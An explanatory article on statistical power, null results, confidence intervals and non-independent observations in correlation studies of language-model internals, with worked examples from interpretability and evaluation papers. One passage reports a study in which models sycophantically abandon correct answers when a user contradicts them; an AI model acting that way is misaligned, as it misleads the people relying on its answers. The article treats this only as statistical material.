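# Statistical power and null results in correlation studies on model internals

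## Correlation studies on model internals and the terms of a significance test

Interpretability research tries to connect what happens inside neural networks, chiefly the large language models behind chatbots, with what the models do. Researchers often measure something inside a model and something about its behaviour, then compute the correlation between the two over many cases. A correlation is a number for how closely two quantities rise and fall together. A large one gives researchers a lead to follow up. One near zero is weaker evidence that the internal measure has nothing to do with the behaviour than people tend to think. How weak depends on the number of cases, how independent they are, how many other correlations the researchers tried, and how well they measured both quantities.

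### What researchers correlate with what

Measures of a model's internals start from activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes text. For every token (a word or a piece of one), each layer of a language model produces hundreds or thousands of activations. A single activation is hard to interpret because one neuron often mixes several unrelated concepts, and one concept may spread over many neurons, a problem that *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) calls polysemanticity.

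A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations to get around this problem. Its encoder turns the list of activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original list from the few nonzero entries. Each entry in the long list is an SAE feature. A feature's activation is zero on most tokens and positive on the rest, and those tokens may have something in common that a person can name, such as hedging language.

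The most direct kind of study compares a feature with a behaviour across prompts. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) recorded how active each feature was while a model wrote its answer and correlated that activity with whether the answer was correct. The correlation needs one number per answer, but an answer usually has many tokens, so the token values have to be pooled. They used the highest value because averaging worked less well for steering the model, which they did by amplifying the features they had picked. A feature can be active during correct answers without helping to produce them, so they did not treat the correlation as proof of causation and tested each candidate by amplifying it and checking whether the model's performance improved.

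Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, ran a similar analysis on GPT-2, a small, old language model. The SAE they used has 24,576 features, 32 for each activation in the layer, and most of the features are active between 1% and 10% of the time. They correlated every feature with a label for whether the answer in the model's input was right or wrong.

They also trained probes, which are small models that predict some property from a network's activations. Here the probes used the activations at the last token to predict whether the answer was correct. If a probe does well on examples outside its training data, the activations contain the information in a form simple enough for a small model to extract. This doesn't show that the network itself uses the information.

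That doubt is one reason to compare a probe's accuracy with a benchmark score across models. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover the grammatical structure of sentences (which word depends on which) from the activations of 32 models. They then tested whether models with higher probe accuracy also did better on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which the model should assign the higher probability to the grammatical sentence. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, but each model gets a single score across all of them, so the plot of probe accuracy against benchmark score has 32 points. They fitted a straight line and tested its slope, which is equivalent to testing the correlation when there is a single predictor.

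A component's measured importance can also go up against the success of an edit, across facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, worked with 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. To measure importance they used a method known as Causal Tracing:

- Add noise to the subject of the prompt ("Paris", say), so that the model loses the answer.
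- Copy the original activations back in at one layer and its neighbours.
- Record how much of the right answer's probability returns.

They then edited the weights at a chosen layer to make the model give a false answer, and measured how much the false answer's probability rose. Each fact therefore has two numbers for a given layer. If the place where a fact seems to be stored is also the best place to overwrite it, the two numbers should rise together.

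### One feature and 400 prompts

Suppose a researcher thinks one SAE feature tracks a model's doubt. The feature should then be more active on prompts the model gets wrong. This prediction is reasonable to check, but it is loose because a model can be wrong without any sign of doubt, as Cho and colleagues stress for questions built on common misconceptions. The researcher runs 400 prompts, records the feature's mean activation on each, gives each answer an error score (higher for a worse answer), and finds a correlation of 0.06 between activation and error.

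That figure is r, the correlation in the sample, which ranges from -1 to 1. At 1 all the points lie exactly on a rising line, at -1 they all lie on a falling one, and at 0 there is no straight-line trend, though there may still be a curved relationship. The square of r is the share of the variance in one measure that a linear fit on the other explains. Here it is 0.0036, or 0.36%.

The 400 prompts are a sample from all the prompts of the same sort that the model might have met. The researcher wants to know the correlation over that whole population, written ρ (rho), but cannot observe it. Another sample of 400 prompts would give a somewhat different r, perhaps 0.01, -0.03 or 0.11, merely because it contained different prompts. Statisticians call this variation sampling error, although it does not involve a mistake. If ρ were exactly zero and the 400 prompts were independent of one another,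 r would fall within about 0.10 of zero in 95% of samples. An r of 0.06 is therefore well within the range that chance alone produces.

### The test and its two errors

A significance test makes that comparison formal. It starts from a null hypothesis, which here is that ρ is zero. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least as far from zero as the observed one, in either direction, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the calculation were true. For r = 0.06 and 400 prompts, the p-value is about 0.23.

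Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value depends on "every other assumption" behind the test. These include assumptions about how the researcher collected the data and chose which analysis to present. If the researcher looked at fifty features and wrote up the most interesting, its p-value does not mean what it would have meant if that feature had been the only one tested and had been named in advance.

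The calculation of a p-value assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so the p-value cannot also measure how likely that hypothesis is. For example, a p of 0.23 does not mean there is a 23% chance that the feature is unrelated to error.

Researchers call a result significant if p is at or below a cut-off, the significance level α, which is usually 0.05. They fix α before seeing the data, then calculate p from the data. With 400 prompts and α at 0.05, r must be at least roughly 0.10 or at most roughly −0.10 to be significant, so an r of 0.06 is not.

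A significance test can be wrong in two ways. A false positive, or Type I error, is a significant result when ρ is zero. If the test's assumptions hold, this happens in a fraction α of the tests where ρ is zero, or one in twenty at α = 0.05. A false negative, or Type II error, is a non-significant result when ρ is not zero. How often this happens depends on α, the number of observations and the true size of ρ.

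Power is one minus the false-negative rate, or the probability that the test gives a significant result if the true correlation has a stated size. The Association for Psychological Science's *Powerful Myths* objects to the common habit of speaking of a study's power as if it had just one, because a test has as many levels of power as there are effect sizes that might interest somebody. This is true of the test on 400 prompts. If ρ were barely above zero, the result would be significant about 5% of the time, hardly more often than if ρ were zero. If ρ were 0.5, the result would almost always be significant. Calling the study underpowered or well powered is therefore informative only if one states the size of the correlation. By convention, most researchers regard 80% power as enough, and the smallest ρ that a design detects with that power is its minimum detectable correlation.

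### The interval around 0.06

Testing only ρ = 0 leaves much of the information in the data unused. The researcher could also test ρ = 0.05, 0.10, or -0.20, and keep every value not rejected at the 0.05 level. These values make up the 95% confidence interval, which here runs from about -0.04 to 0.16. The interval includes zero, as the non-significant result implies, but it also includes many other values.

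The "95%" describes how often the procedure succeeds. If many researchers each drew 400 prompts and built an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain ρ. Any one interval either contains ρ or does not. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, warn against the more natural reading, that ρ has a 95% probability of lying between -0.04 and 0.16. That probability would depend on a prior, a view of which values were plausible before seeing the data, and the interval is calculated without one.

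The misreading is common, but confidence intervals still seem to help readers. According to the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, people who see results with intervals are less likely to simply conclude that an effect is present or absent, and more likely to discuss the range of sizes it might have.

### "No significant correlation" and "no correlation"

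When the p-value is high, the researcher can accurately write that "there was no statistically significant correlation between the feature's activation and the error score." The test does not support writing that "the feature's activation does not correlate with the error score," because that is a claim about ρ. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, allows only the first wording in this case and reports that around half of scientific papers wrongly use the second.

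A test of ρ = 0 can show that data fit zero badly, but data that fit zero well also fit other values well, and the test gives no reason to prefer zero among them. In the example, a true correlation of 0.12 is as far above the observed 0.06 as zero is below it, and it fits the data about equally well. If p = 0.23 counted as support for zero, it would equally support 0.12. As Greenland and colleagues point out, the value most compatible with the data is the observed one, here 0.06.

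"No correlation" is also an odd claim if taken literally. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* repeats an old argument that an effect of exactly zero hardly ever occurs in a real population, so a larger sample would very likely have made the non-significant result significant. The argument comes from psychology and may not fully apply to features inside a network. But if it is even roughly right, researchers should ask whether ρ is large enough to matter, rather than whether it is exactly zero. Equivalence testing addresses this question directly, since it can show that a correlation is too small to matter.

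The result still has value. *Statistical significance and its critics* holds that the mistake is inferring "proved null" from "not significant", and that people should stop making that inference but keep the test. With 400 prompts, a true correlation of 0.3 lies far outside the interval, so a researcher who had expected the feature to be a strong indicator of error can fairly give up that expectation. We can't tell from the numbers so far whether a correlation of 0.16 would be useful.

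A null finding is a result in which the test did not reject zero correlation, whatever the explanation. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists three possible explanations: there is no effect, there is an effect that the study lacked the power to detect, or the data are ambiguous. A researcher cannot tell from the p-value which one applies. In the doubt feature's case, the hypothesis that it tracks doubt may be wrong. Or ρ may be 0.1, and the researcher drew an unlucky sample. Or the feature may respond sharply at a single token in each answer, and averaging over tokens may have hidden the response. All of these are compatible with r = 0.06, p = 0.23 and an interval from -0.04 to 0.16.

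## The smallest correlation a given sample can detect

With 400 prompts, the sample correlation r has to be at least about 0.10 from zero to be significant. If the true correlation ρ is 0.10, the study will detect it only about half the time, because roughly half of all samples will give an r below 0.10 and lead to a null finding. For an 80% chance of a significant result, ρ has to exceed the cut-off by an amount that depends on how much r varies from one sample to the next.

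### Fisher's transformation

The standard error of r (its standard deviation across repeated samples) is awkward to calculate because it depends on ρ itself. With 400 observations, it is about 0.05 when ρ is 0 but only about 0.01 when ρ is 0.9, because r cannot exceed 1 and its values cluster below that limit. They also spread further below 0.9 than above it, so an interval that extends equally far on both sides of r would be wrong.

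About a century ago the statistician Ronald Fisher found a change of scale that removes most of both problems:

z = atanh(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The function atanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, barely changes small correlations but stretches large ones. An r of 0.06 becomes 0.0601 and an r of 0.30 becomes 0.31, but 0.90 becomes 1.47 and 0.99 becomes 2.65. This stretching cancels the crowding of sample correlations near 1, so z = atanh(r) follows a nearly normal distribution centred on atanh(ρ). Its standard error is close to 1/√(n − 3) whatever ρ is, where n is the number of observations. Subtracting 3 improves the approximation in small samples. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, converts z back to a correlation.

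For 400 prompts, the standard error is 1/√397, or 0.050. On the z scale, the interval around the doubt feature's correlation is therefore 0.060 ± 1.96 × 0.050. Applying tanh to the endpoints gives an interval from −0.04 to 0.16 on the correlation scale.

### The formula and what it gives

The minimum detectable correlation takes four steps from here, for a test at α = 0.05 that counts correlations in either direction:

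1. If ρ is zero, z is centred on zero, and 5% of samples fall more than 1.96 standard errors away from it. A result is therefore significant when z is at least 1.96/√(n − 3) from zero.
2. If ρ is not zero, z is centred on atanh(ρ) instead, with the same standard error.
3. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above the point that is 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. Power is therefore 80% when atanh(ρ) is 0.84 standard errors above the cut-off.
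4. The two distances add up, so atanh(ρ) must equal (1.96 + 0.84)/√(n − 3).

Applying tanh to both sides gives the formula:

minimum detectable ρ = tanh[2.80 / √(n − 3)]

For 400 prompts, the smallest detectable correlation at 80% power is tanh(2.80/√397) = tanh(0.141) ≈ 0.14. The derivation leaves out samples that are significant in the wrong direction, but at 80% power these are far too rare to matter. Requiring 90% power replaces 0.84 with 1.28, which raises the smallest detectable correlation for 400 prompts to 0.16.

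| Observations (n) | Smallest r that is significant | Minimum detectable correlation (80% power) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 32 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The middle column uses the same formula without the 0.84, and people often confuse it with the right-hand column. An r of 0.12 from 400 prompts is significant even though it is below the minimum detectable correlation of 0.14. The 0.14 is how large ρ must be for the study to reach significance reliably, but a study can also reach significance by luck when ρ is smaller.

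The top rows show that a comparison across a few models can detect only large correlations. With six models, ρ would have to be 0.92 for the study to have an 80% chance of a significant result, and hardly any two distinct measures are that closely related. With 32 models, the number that Agarwal and colleagues plotted, ρ would have to be 0.48. In the last row, 10,000 observations are enough to detect a correlation of 0.03, which explains less than 0.1% of the variance and may have no practical use. Those observations must be independent, so 10,000 tokens from 400 prompts would not count as 10,000 observations.

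### Half the correlation, four times the data

A researcher who is planning a study usually starts with the correlation and needs the number of observations. Solving the formula for n gives:

n = 3 + [2.80 / atanh(ρ)]²

Detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 29 observations, 0.3 takes about 85, and 0.1 takes about 783. (The last figure uses 2.8016, the sum before rounding.) *Sample Size for Pearson's Correlation*, from the statistics package StatsDirect, works through an example with a true correlation of 0.4 and gets 46.73, which it rounds up to 47 pairs. The formula above gives the same number. Rounding up makes very little difference, since power is 79.3% with 46 pairs and 80.2% with 47.

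Detecting a correlation of 0.05 instead of 0.1 raises the required number of observations from 783 to about 3,137, a factor of four. Chance deviations only partly cancel when averaged, so the noise shrinks with the square root of n. Detecting a correlation half as large requires halving the noise, which takes four times the data. For correlations below about 0.3, atanh(ρ) is nearly equal to ρ, so n is close to 8/ρ², which is simple enough to work out mentally while reading a paper.

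How hard it is to collect four times the data depends on what the observations are. Running another 1,200 prompts may take only a few hours of computing. If each observation is a trained language model, enough suitable models may not exist, and the researcher then has to accept the minimum detectable correlation for the number available.

To reliably detect a correlation of 0.06 in a second study, the researcher with the doubt feature would need about 2,180 prompts. But 0.06 is only an estimate. If ρ is really 0.16, the top of the interval, about 300 prompts would be enough, and if ρ is zero, no number would be enough. *Common Misteaks*, a University of Texas at Austin teaching page on statistical errors, accepts that a completed study can help set the sample size of a future one, but the first study would help very little here. The researcher would do better to decide which correlation would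 matter and plan for that one.

### When the formula fails

The standard error 1/√(n − 3) assumes that the observations are independent and that the two measures roughly follow a joint normal distribution. SAE features are often far from meeting the second condition. A feature that is active on few tokens has a mean activation near zero on most prompts and a high one on a few, and those few prompts largely determine r.

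A single outlying prompt can produce a significant correlation. If activation and error have zero correlation across 399 prompts, and one more prompt is added on which both are ten standard deviations above their means, the correlation over all 400 becomes 0.20. This is twice the cut-off for significance, and p falls below 0.001. The test's output would not show that one prompt produced this result, but a scatter plot would.

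Heavy tails affect the power calculation more than the significance test. If the two measures are independent, the standard deviation of r across random pairings is 1/√(n − 1) whatever their distributions, so the false-positive rate is often tolerable in large samples. Power and confidence intervals depend on how r varies when ρ is not zero, and heavy tails can make it vary much more than Fisher's formula implies. When they do, the minimum detectable correlation is higher than the table shows.

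In very small samples, z is only approximately normal. A permutation test doesn't assume normality. The researcher shuffles the error scores among the prompts, recomputes r, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an r at least as far from zero as the real one. This controls the false-positive rate but cannot make up for a small sample. For example, four models can be ranked in only 24 orders, so even a ranking that matches the hypothesis exactly has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083.

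#### Ranks

The usual remedy for outliers is Spearman's rank correlation. The researcher ranks the values of each quantity from lowest to highest and correlates the ranks. The prompt that was ten standard deviations out is now just the highest of 400, and it moves the correlation by less than 0.01. Spearman's coefficient measures whether one quantity tends to rise with the other, even if the relationship is curved, while Pearson's measures how well a straight line fits.

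A common approximation for the standard error of Spearman's coefficient on the z scale is √[1.06/(n − 3)], about 3% larger than Fisher's. At 400 prompts, the minimum detectable correlation is still 0.14. The *Sample Size Calculator* from NIVEDI, an Indian veterinary institute, applies Fisher's formula unchanged to Spearman's coefficient and labels the result an approximation. Both formulas assume that few values tie. If a feature doesn't activate on 300 of the 400 prompts, those 300 share one rank and neither formula is reliable.

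#### Resampling and simulation

The bootstrap estimates the variation in r from the data instead of from a formula. The researcher draws 400 prompts at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, computes r for the draw, and does this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is a rough confidence interval. It reflects any skew and outliers in the sample, but not values the sample missed. The bootstrap is useful for the 400 prompts, but it is close to useless for a handful of models, partly because six models allow only 462 different draws.

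Simulation is the most general way to calculate power. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure that works for nearly any test. The researcher writes a short program that generates many artificial datasets with a chosen n and true effect, then runs the planned test on each one. Power is the share of datasets in which the result is significant and has the right sign. For the doubt feature, the program could draw activations from a pilot run, so that they have the real skew, and generate error scores that have a true correlation of 0.10 with them.

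Every such program relies on guesses, especially about the effect size. Card and colleagues recommend computing power over a range of plausible values. They say the simulations take minutes on a laptop, so computing time is not a good reason to skip them.

### Power at stated values and power at the observed value

A sensitivity analysis computes power for a range of assumed values of ρ. With 400 prompts, Fisher's approximation gives 17% power at ρ = 0.05, 52% at 0.10, 85% at 0.15 and 98% at 0.20. These figures describe the design and don't depend on the observed r, so the researcher could have computed them before running any prompts.

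"Observed power" is a different calculation. It treats the correlation just found as the true one and gives the probability that a study of the same size would produce a significant result. For r = 0.06 and 400 prompts, that probability is 22%. Researchers have taken a low figure to suggest that the effect may be real and the study was too small to find it, and a high figure to mean that the study would have found an effect if there had been one.

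Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that neither argument can work. They found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended some form of power calculation after a non-significant test, and at least two journals asked for one as policy. For a correlation, the test statistic is atanh(r) × √(n − 3), the number of standard errors between the result and zero. For the doubt feature it is 1.20. The p-value is the probability that a normal variable centred on 0 falls at least 1.20 from zero in either direction. Observed power is the probability that a normal variable centred on 1.20 falls beyond 1.96 in either direction. The flaw in both arguments is that the p-value and observed power depend on the data only through this 1.20, so anyone who knows one can calculate the other.

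A p of 0.50 always corresponds to an observed power of about 10%, a p of 0.10 to 38%, and a p of 0.01 to 73%. (A p of 0.23 corresponds to 22%, but the similarity of the two numbers is a coincidence.) When p is exactly 0.05, the normal curve is centred on the cut-off, so half of the curve lies beyond it and observed power is 50%. A non-significant result in this kind of test therefore always has an observed power below about 50%, which means a researcher can always use observed power to blame low power for the result and can never use it to claim that power was high.

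Two studies with the same p-value have the same observed power, whatever their sample sizes. Suppose another researcher had run just 8 prompts and found r = 0.49. The p-value would again be 0.23 and observed power would again be 22%, even though the minimum detectable correlation is 0.85 with 8 prompts and 0.14 with 400. Observed power therefore can't be used to distinguish a hopeless design from a fairly good one.

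Hoenig and Heisey also point out that observed power ranks null findings in the wrong order. Suppose two studies, each of 400 prompts, find r = 0.06 and r = 0.09. Neither result is significant. The second is weaker evidence for zero correlation, because its r is further from zero and its p-value is lower (0.07 against 0.23). But its observed power is higher (44% against 22%), so anyone who thinks high power makes a null finding more convincing would count it as the stronger evidence.

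Replication Index's *The Abuse of Effect Sizes*, a post on a blog about replication in psychology, finds part of this criticism unconvincing, because many useful statistics, including confidence intervals, are transformations of one another and nobody proposes to abolish them. According to the post, the serious fault is that observed power treats a noisy estimate as if it were the truth. For example, if every true effect were zero, 5% of tests would be significant, but those tests would have an average observed power of about 62%. This objection is fair, and it doesn't apply to confidence intervals, which show the uncertainty that observed power hides. An earlier post on the same blog, *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016), argues that people cite the 2001 article too broadly, since its warning is about judging a single test by its own observed effect. The two sides reach the same conclusion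 about a single null finding, which is the case here.

#### What happens to the detectable correlation once the data are in

Hoenig and Heisey object to treating a detectable effect, such as those in the table above, as an upper bound on the true one. For example, the study of the doubt feature had 80% power at ρ = 0.14, but its null result does not show that ρ is probably below 0.14. The study had 85% power at ρ = 0.15, yet the data do not reject that value, because the 95% interval runs to 0.16. In a more extreme example that Hoenig and Heisey constructed, the power is 97.4% at a value inside the interval.

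The power figure is misleading here because it uses only the fact that the result was not significant and leaves out the value of r. With 400 prompts, an r of 0.09 and an r of −0.05 are both non-significant, but only the first is compatible with a true correlation of 0.18. Hoenig and Heisey conclude that once a researcher has a confidence interval, power calculations add nothing to the interpretation of the data.

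A sensitivity analysis is still the right tool for deciding whether to run a study, and it is often the only tool for a reader who has just a sample size and the words "no significant correlation". A statistics page at East Carolina University ranks the options sensibly. It puts calculating the sample size in advance first and the width of the confidence interval second. It calls power computed afterwards at an effect that would matter "a poor third choice", and power at the observed effect "pathetic".

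### Power analyses in machine-learning papers

*NLPStatTest* (2020), which introduced a toolkit for comparing language-processing systems, described power analysis as rarely used in that field, though standard in psychology and clinical trials, and tried to change this. In the same year, Card and colleagues studied the power of comparisons on GLUE, then a popular set of language tasks on which researchers compared models by accuracy. On one task, with 1,725 test items, they estimated that a new model would have to beat the best existing one by 1.62 percentage points for a test to have 80% power. The average improvement that papers claimed on that task was 0.63 points. Across tasks, they predicted that only 46% of the comparisons they collected had adequate power. These comparisons used accuracy rather than correlations, and the models are long out of date, but a small test set limits which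 correlations a study can detect in the same way.

Researchers have since begun to report power analyses with correlations too. Three recent ones serve quite different purposes. None of them is directly about a model's internals, but the arithmetic is the same.

#### STAMP: power for correlations already found

In *STAMP*, Mahbub and Biswas (2026) proposed a score that predicts how well an image classifier will do on images from a new source, such as another hospital. They computed the score for 44 chest X-ray models and 27 general image models and correlated it with the models' actual performance, using Spearman's coefficient. The correlations ranged from 0.844 to 0.855 on three of the four hospital datasets and from 0.905 to 0.984 on the five general ones.

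They then simulated the test's power at stated true correlations. At 0.5, power was 68% with 27 models and 87% with 44. At 0.7, it was 97% with 27 models and over 99% with 44. This is a proper and useful sensitivity analysis. Fisher's formula would have given 77% and 94% at a true correlation of 0.5, overestimating the power for these rank correlations. It is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the ranks and how much from the way they generated the artificial data.

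But they then calculate power at the correlations they observed and report values above 99.8%. This is observed power, which only restates that the p-values were tiny. They also take high power to rule out "under-powered false positives", but a test's false-positive rate is α whether its power is high or low. Low power does raise the share of false positives among a field's significant results, but high power to detect a correlation of 0.85 doesn't show that a particular observed correlation of 0.85 is real. Their confidence intervals are much better evidence. For the correlation of 0.855, the interval runs from 0.72 to 0.92, well above zero.

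The fourth hospital dataset is an exception to Mahbub and Biswas's claim that their sample sizes give high power "for all reported correlations". The correlation there was 0.311 (p = 0.044, interval from 0.02 to 0.56). With 44 models, the minimum detectable correlation is about 0.41 by Fisher's formula, and a true correlation of 0.311 would be significant only a little more than half the time. Mahbub and Biswas attribute the low correlation to a mismatch between the diseases in the two sets of labels, and they may well be right. It rose to 0.663 when they matched the diseases.

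#### Six models and an inconclusive result

Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, tested whether models give up correct answers when a user contradicts them. Six models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. GPT-4.1 initially called 92.5% of the reviews genuine, far more than any other model. Jittham suspected a ceiling effect, because a model that already calls almost every review genuine has little room to move further in that direction under pressure. If so, models with a higher initial rate of "genuine" verdicts should give up fewer correct answers. The correlation across the six models was −0.16, with p = 0.77.

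Jittham calculated that detecting a correlation of 0.50 with 80% power would take about 29 models, and correctly called the result "inconclusive, not evidence against the ceiling effect". With six models, r is significant only if it is above 0.81 or below −0.81. The 95% interval from Fisher's formula is −0.86 to 0.75 (Jittham gives −0.85 to 0.70), which includes nearly every correlation that anyone might have predicted.

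The paper's wording is less careful elsewhere. The main text calls the correlation "only suggestive support" for the ceiling effect, while an appendix uses it to claim that initial credulity does not straightforwardly predict capitulation. These interpretations conflict, and the interval is too wide to support either. Jittham also recommends that future studies use at least 15 to 20 models, but the minimum detectable correlations at those sample sizes are 0.67 and 0.59 respectively, still above the paper's own target of 0.50.

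Jittham observes that GPT-4.1 largely drives the relationship. Removing it from the six models and recomputing the correlation from the published figures changes a weak negative correlation to a fairly strong positive one (r = +0.54). Neither correlation is significant.

#### T-FIX: power as a defence of a null finding

In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that scores whether a language model's explanation rests on the considerations an expert would use. To find out whether models that answer correctly also explain themselves like experts, they correlated the explanation score with accuracy for seven tasks and four ways of prompting, and averaged the result over six models. Most of the correlations were small or not significant.

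To show that the null results were not due to too few examples, they used Fisher's transformation to calculate power for the 100 examples in each task. This gave 17% power at ρ = 0.10, 52% at 0.20, 71% at 0.25 and 86% at 0.30. Since 0.30 is by convention a medium-sized correlation, they concluded that the benchmark could detect "any practically meaningful correlation" and that the null results were strong evidence that accuracy and expert-like explanation are largely independent.

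The calculation is a sensitivity analysis, and it usefully reports power at small correlations as well as at 0.30. However, the conclusion is stronger than these power figures support. If the true correlation on a task were 0.20, a test on 100 examples would miss it about half the time, and if it were 0.10, the test would miss it five times out of six. Whether a correlation of 0.20 would be practically meaningful here depends on the explanations, and cannot be determined from the convention that calls 0.30 medium.

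Even with 86% power to detect a correlation of 0.30, a nonsignificant result does not rule out a correlation of that size. Suppose one of the correlations was 0.15. With 100 examples, p would be 0.14 and the confidence interval would run from −0.05 to 0.34, which includes 0.30. The interval would exclude 0.30 only if r were below about 0.11. Havaldar and colleagues had the correlations, so they could have reported an interval for each one and shown which intervals exclude 0.30.

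Their many null results make their case stronger than one would. Seven tasks and four ways of prompting make 28 combinations. If we treat each as a single test on 100 examples, we would expect about 15 of the 28 to be significant if the true correlation were 0.20 everywhere, which is hard to reconcile with results that were mostly small or not significant. If it were 0.10 everywhere, we would expect only about 5, which is much harder to tell apart from no correlation. So the pattern probably does count against a general correlation of 0.20, more than any single test could. How much it counts is uncertain, because the four ways of prompting reuse the same 100 examples in each task, so the 28 tests carry less information than 28 separate ones.

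## What counts as one observation

The formula for the minimum detectable correlation assumes that the n observations are independent, but tokens from the same response are not. They share a topic and a style, and each token's activations depend on the text before it, so a feature that is active on one token is more likely than usual to be active on the next. As a result, 10,000 tokens may give no more information than a few hundred independent observations. The detectable correlation of 0.03 for n = 10,000 would then be far too low.

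The unit of analysis is whatever an analysis counts as one observation. It can be a token, a response, a prompt, a template behind several prompts, or a whole model. Pseudoreplication means treating related measurements as independent. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, reviewed one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found it in 12% of the papers. He suspected it in another 36%, which gave too little detail to tell. Pseudoreplication is easy to miss because it doesn't change r, but makes the standard error, the interval and the p-value too small.

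### How alike the tokens of a response are

Tokens from the same response can have activations similar enough for a classifier to identify the response. R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, produced over 10,000 tokens in answering 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. A logistic regression using only the layer 10 activations identified which of the 50 responses a token came from more than 90% of the time on tokens outside its training data, against about 2% for guessing. A random forest, another classifier, reached 65%, so the figure depends on the method, but both results are far above chance.

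Treating tokens from the same response as independent observations can make a probe's test score misleading. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on single tokens from 50 responses to predict whether the model's final answer is correct, and sets aside a random fifth of the tokens for testing. Nearly every test token then comes from a response that also has tokens in the training data. The probe can score well by learning to identify each response and memorising whether it was correct, without finding any general sign of correctness. Keeping all the tokens of a response on the same side of the split prevents this.

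For a correlation, the relevant quantity is the intraclass correlation (ICC) of each measure, which is the share of its variance that lies between groups rather than within them. It is also the correlation between two random members of the same group. An ICC of 0 means tokens from one response are no more alike than tokens from different responses, and an ICC of 1 means all tokens in a response have the same value. A label that applies to a whole response, such as whether the answer was correct, therefore has an ICC of 1. For other measures, the researcher can estimate the ICC from a one-way analysis of variance as (B − W)/(B + (m − 1)W), where B and W are the mean squares between and within groups and m is the group size.

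The 90% accuracy is not an ICC. The classifier used all the activations in the layer together, and any single feature may differ much less between responses.

### The variance of r when observations come in groups

Suppose n observations fall into equal groups of m, and the two measures x and y are unrelated. Rescale both to mean 0 and variance 1. The sample correlation is then close to the average of the products xᵢyᵢ, and its variance is a sum over all pairs of observations:

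Var(r) ≈ (1/n²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ E[xᵢxⱼ] × E[yᵢyⱼ]

E stands for the expected value, and each term splits into two factors because x and y are unrelated. The terms are easy to count:

- Each of the n observations paired with itself contributes 1 × 1.
- Each observation has m − 1 others in its group, which gives n(m − 1) pairs. Each contributes ICC(x) × ICC(y).
- Pairs from different groups contribute 0.

Adding these up gives:

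Var(r) ≈ (1/n) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC(x) × ICC(y)]

If the observations were independent, the variance would be about 1/n, so the bracket is the factor by which grouping inflates the variance. Dividing n by the bracket gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give the same precision. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give the same expression for the slope of a regression and trace it to work by several statisticians in the early 1980s.

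The two ICCs multiply because a chance correlation between groups can arise only if both measures vary between groups. If either ICC is zero, grouping does no harm. If one of them is 1, even a tiny value of the other can matter. Cameron and Miller repeat an example from the economist Brent Moulton, who studied the earnings of 18,946 workers in 49 US states. The errors of his regression had an ICC of only 0.032 within states. But a measure such as state policy is the same for everyone in a state, and each state had 387 workers on average. As a result, the estimated variance was 13.3 times too small and the standard error 3.7 times too small.

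The simpler formula that survey statisticians call the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, applies to an average, or to a correlation in which one of the measures has an ICC of 1. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses it for the rate at which a model gives harmful responses, and calculates that with 25 prompts per group and an ICC of 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one. For a correlation between two measures that both have an ICC of 0.1, the same groups would inflate the variance by a factor of 1.24, leaving an effective sample size of 81% of the nominal one.

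### 10,000 tokens from 50 responses

Suppose a researcher has 50 responses of 200 tokens each, a correctness label for each response, and a feature with an ICC of 0.3. The variance inflation is 1 + 199 × 1 × 0.3 = 60.7, and the effective sample size is 10,000/60.7, or about 165. The detectable token-level correlation is 0.22, about eight times the 0.03 that would be detectable if all 10,000 tokens were independent.

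Ignoring the grouping would also produce far too many false positives. The true standard error of r is about 0.078, but the test would use 0.01, so any correlation beyond 0.02 would count as significant. If the feature and the label were unrelated, the test would still give a significant result about 80% of the time.

Averaging within responses leads to the same test. The researcher takes the feature's mean activation in each response and correlates the 50 means with the 50 labels. Averaging removes nearly all the variance within responses, so the variance of the feature falls from 1 to 0.3 + 0.7/200 = 0.3035. Its covariance with the label stays the same, because the label doesn't vary within a response. The correlation therefore grows by a factor of 1/√0.3035, or 1.82. So does its standard error, from 1/√165 = 0.078 to 1/√50 = 0.141, and the ratio between them, which decides significance,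 does not change. With 50 observations the detectable correlation is 0.39, which is 0.21 on the token scale. (It isn't exactly 0.22 because Fisher's formula is an approximation.)

The 50 responses provide only 50 independent labels. They can count as 165 observations for the token-level correlation, but that correlation cannot exceed √0.3 = 0.55 here, however well the label matches the feature's average.

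The table shows what more data would do if the feature's ICC stayed at 0.3.

| Design | Tokens | Variance inflation | Effective n | Detectable token-level correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 responses of 200 tokens | 10,000 | 60.7 | 165 | 0.22 |
| 50 responses of 2,000 tokens | 100,000 | 600.7 | 166 | 0.22 |
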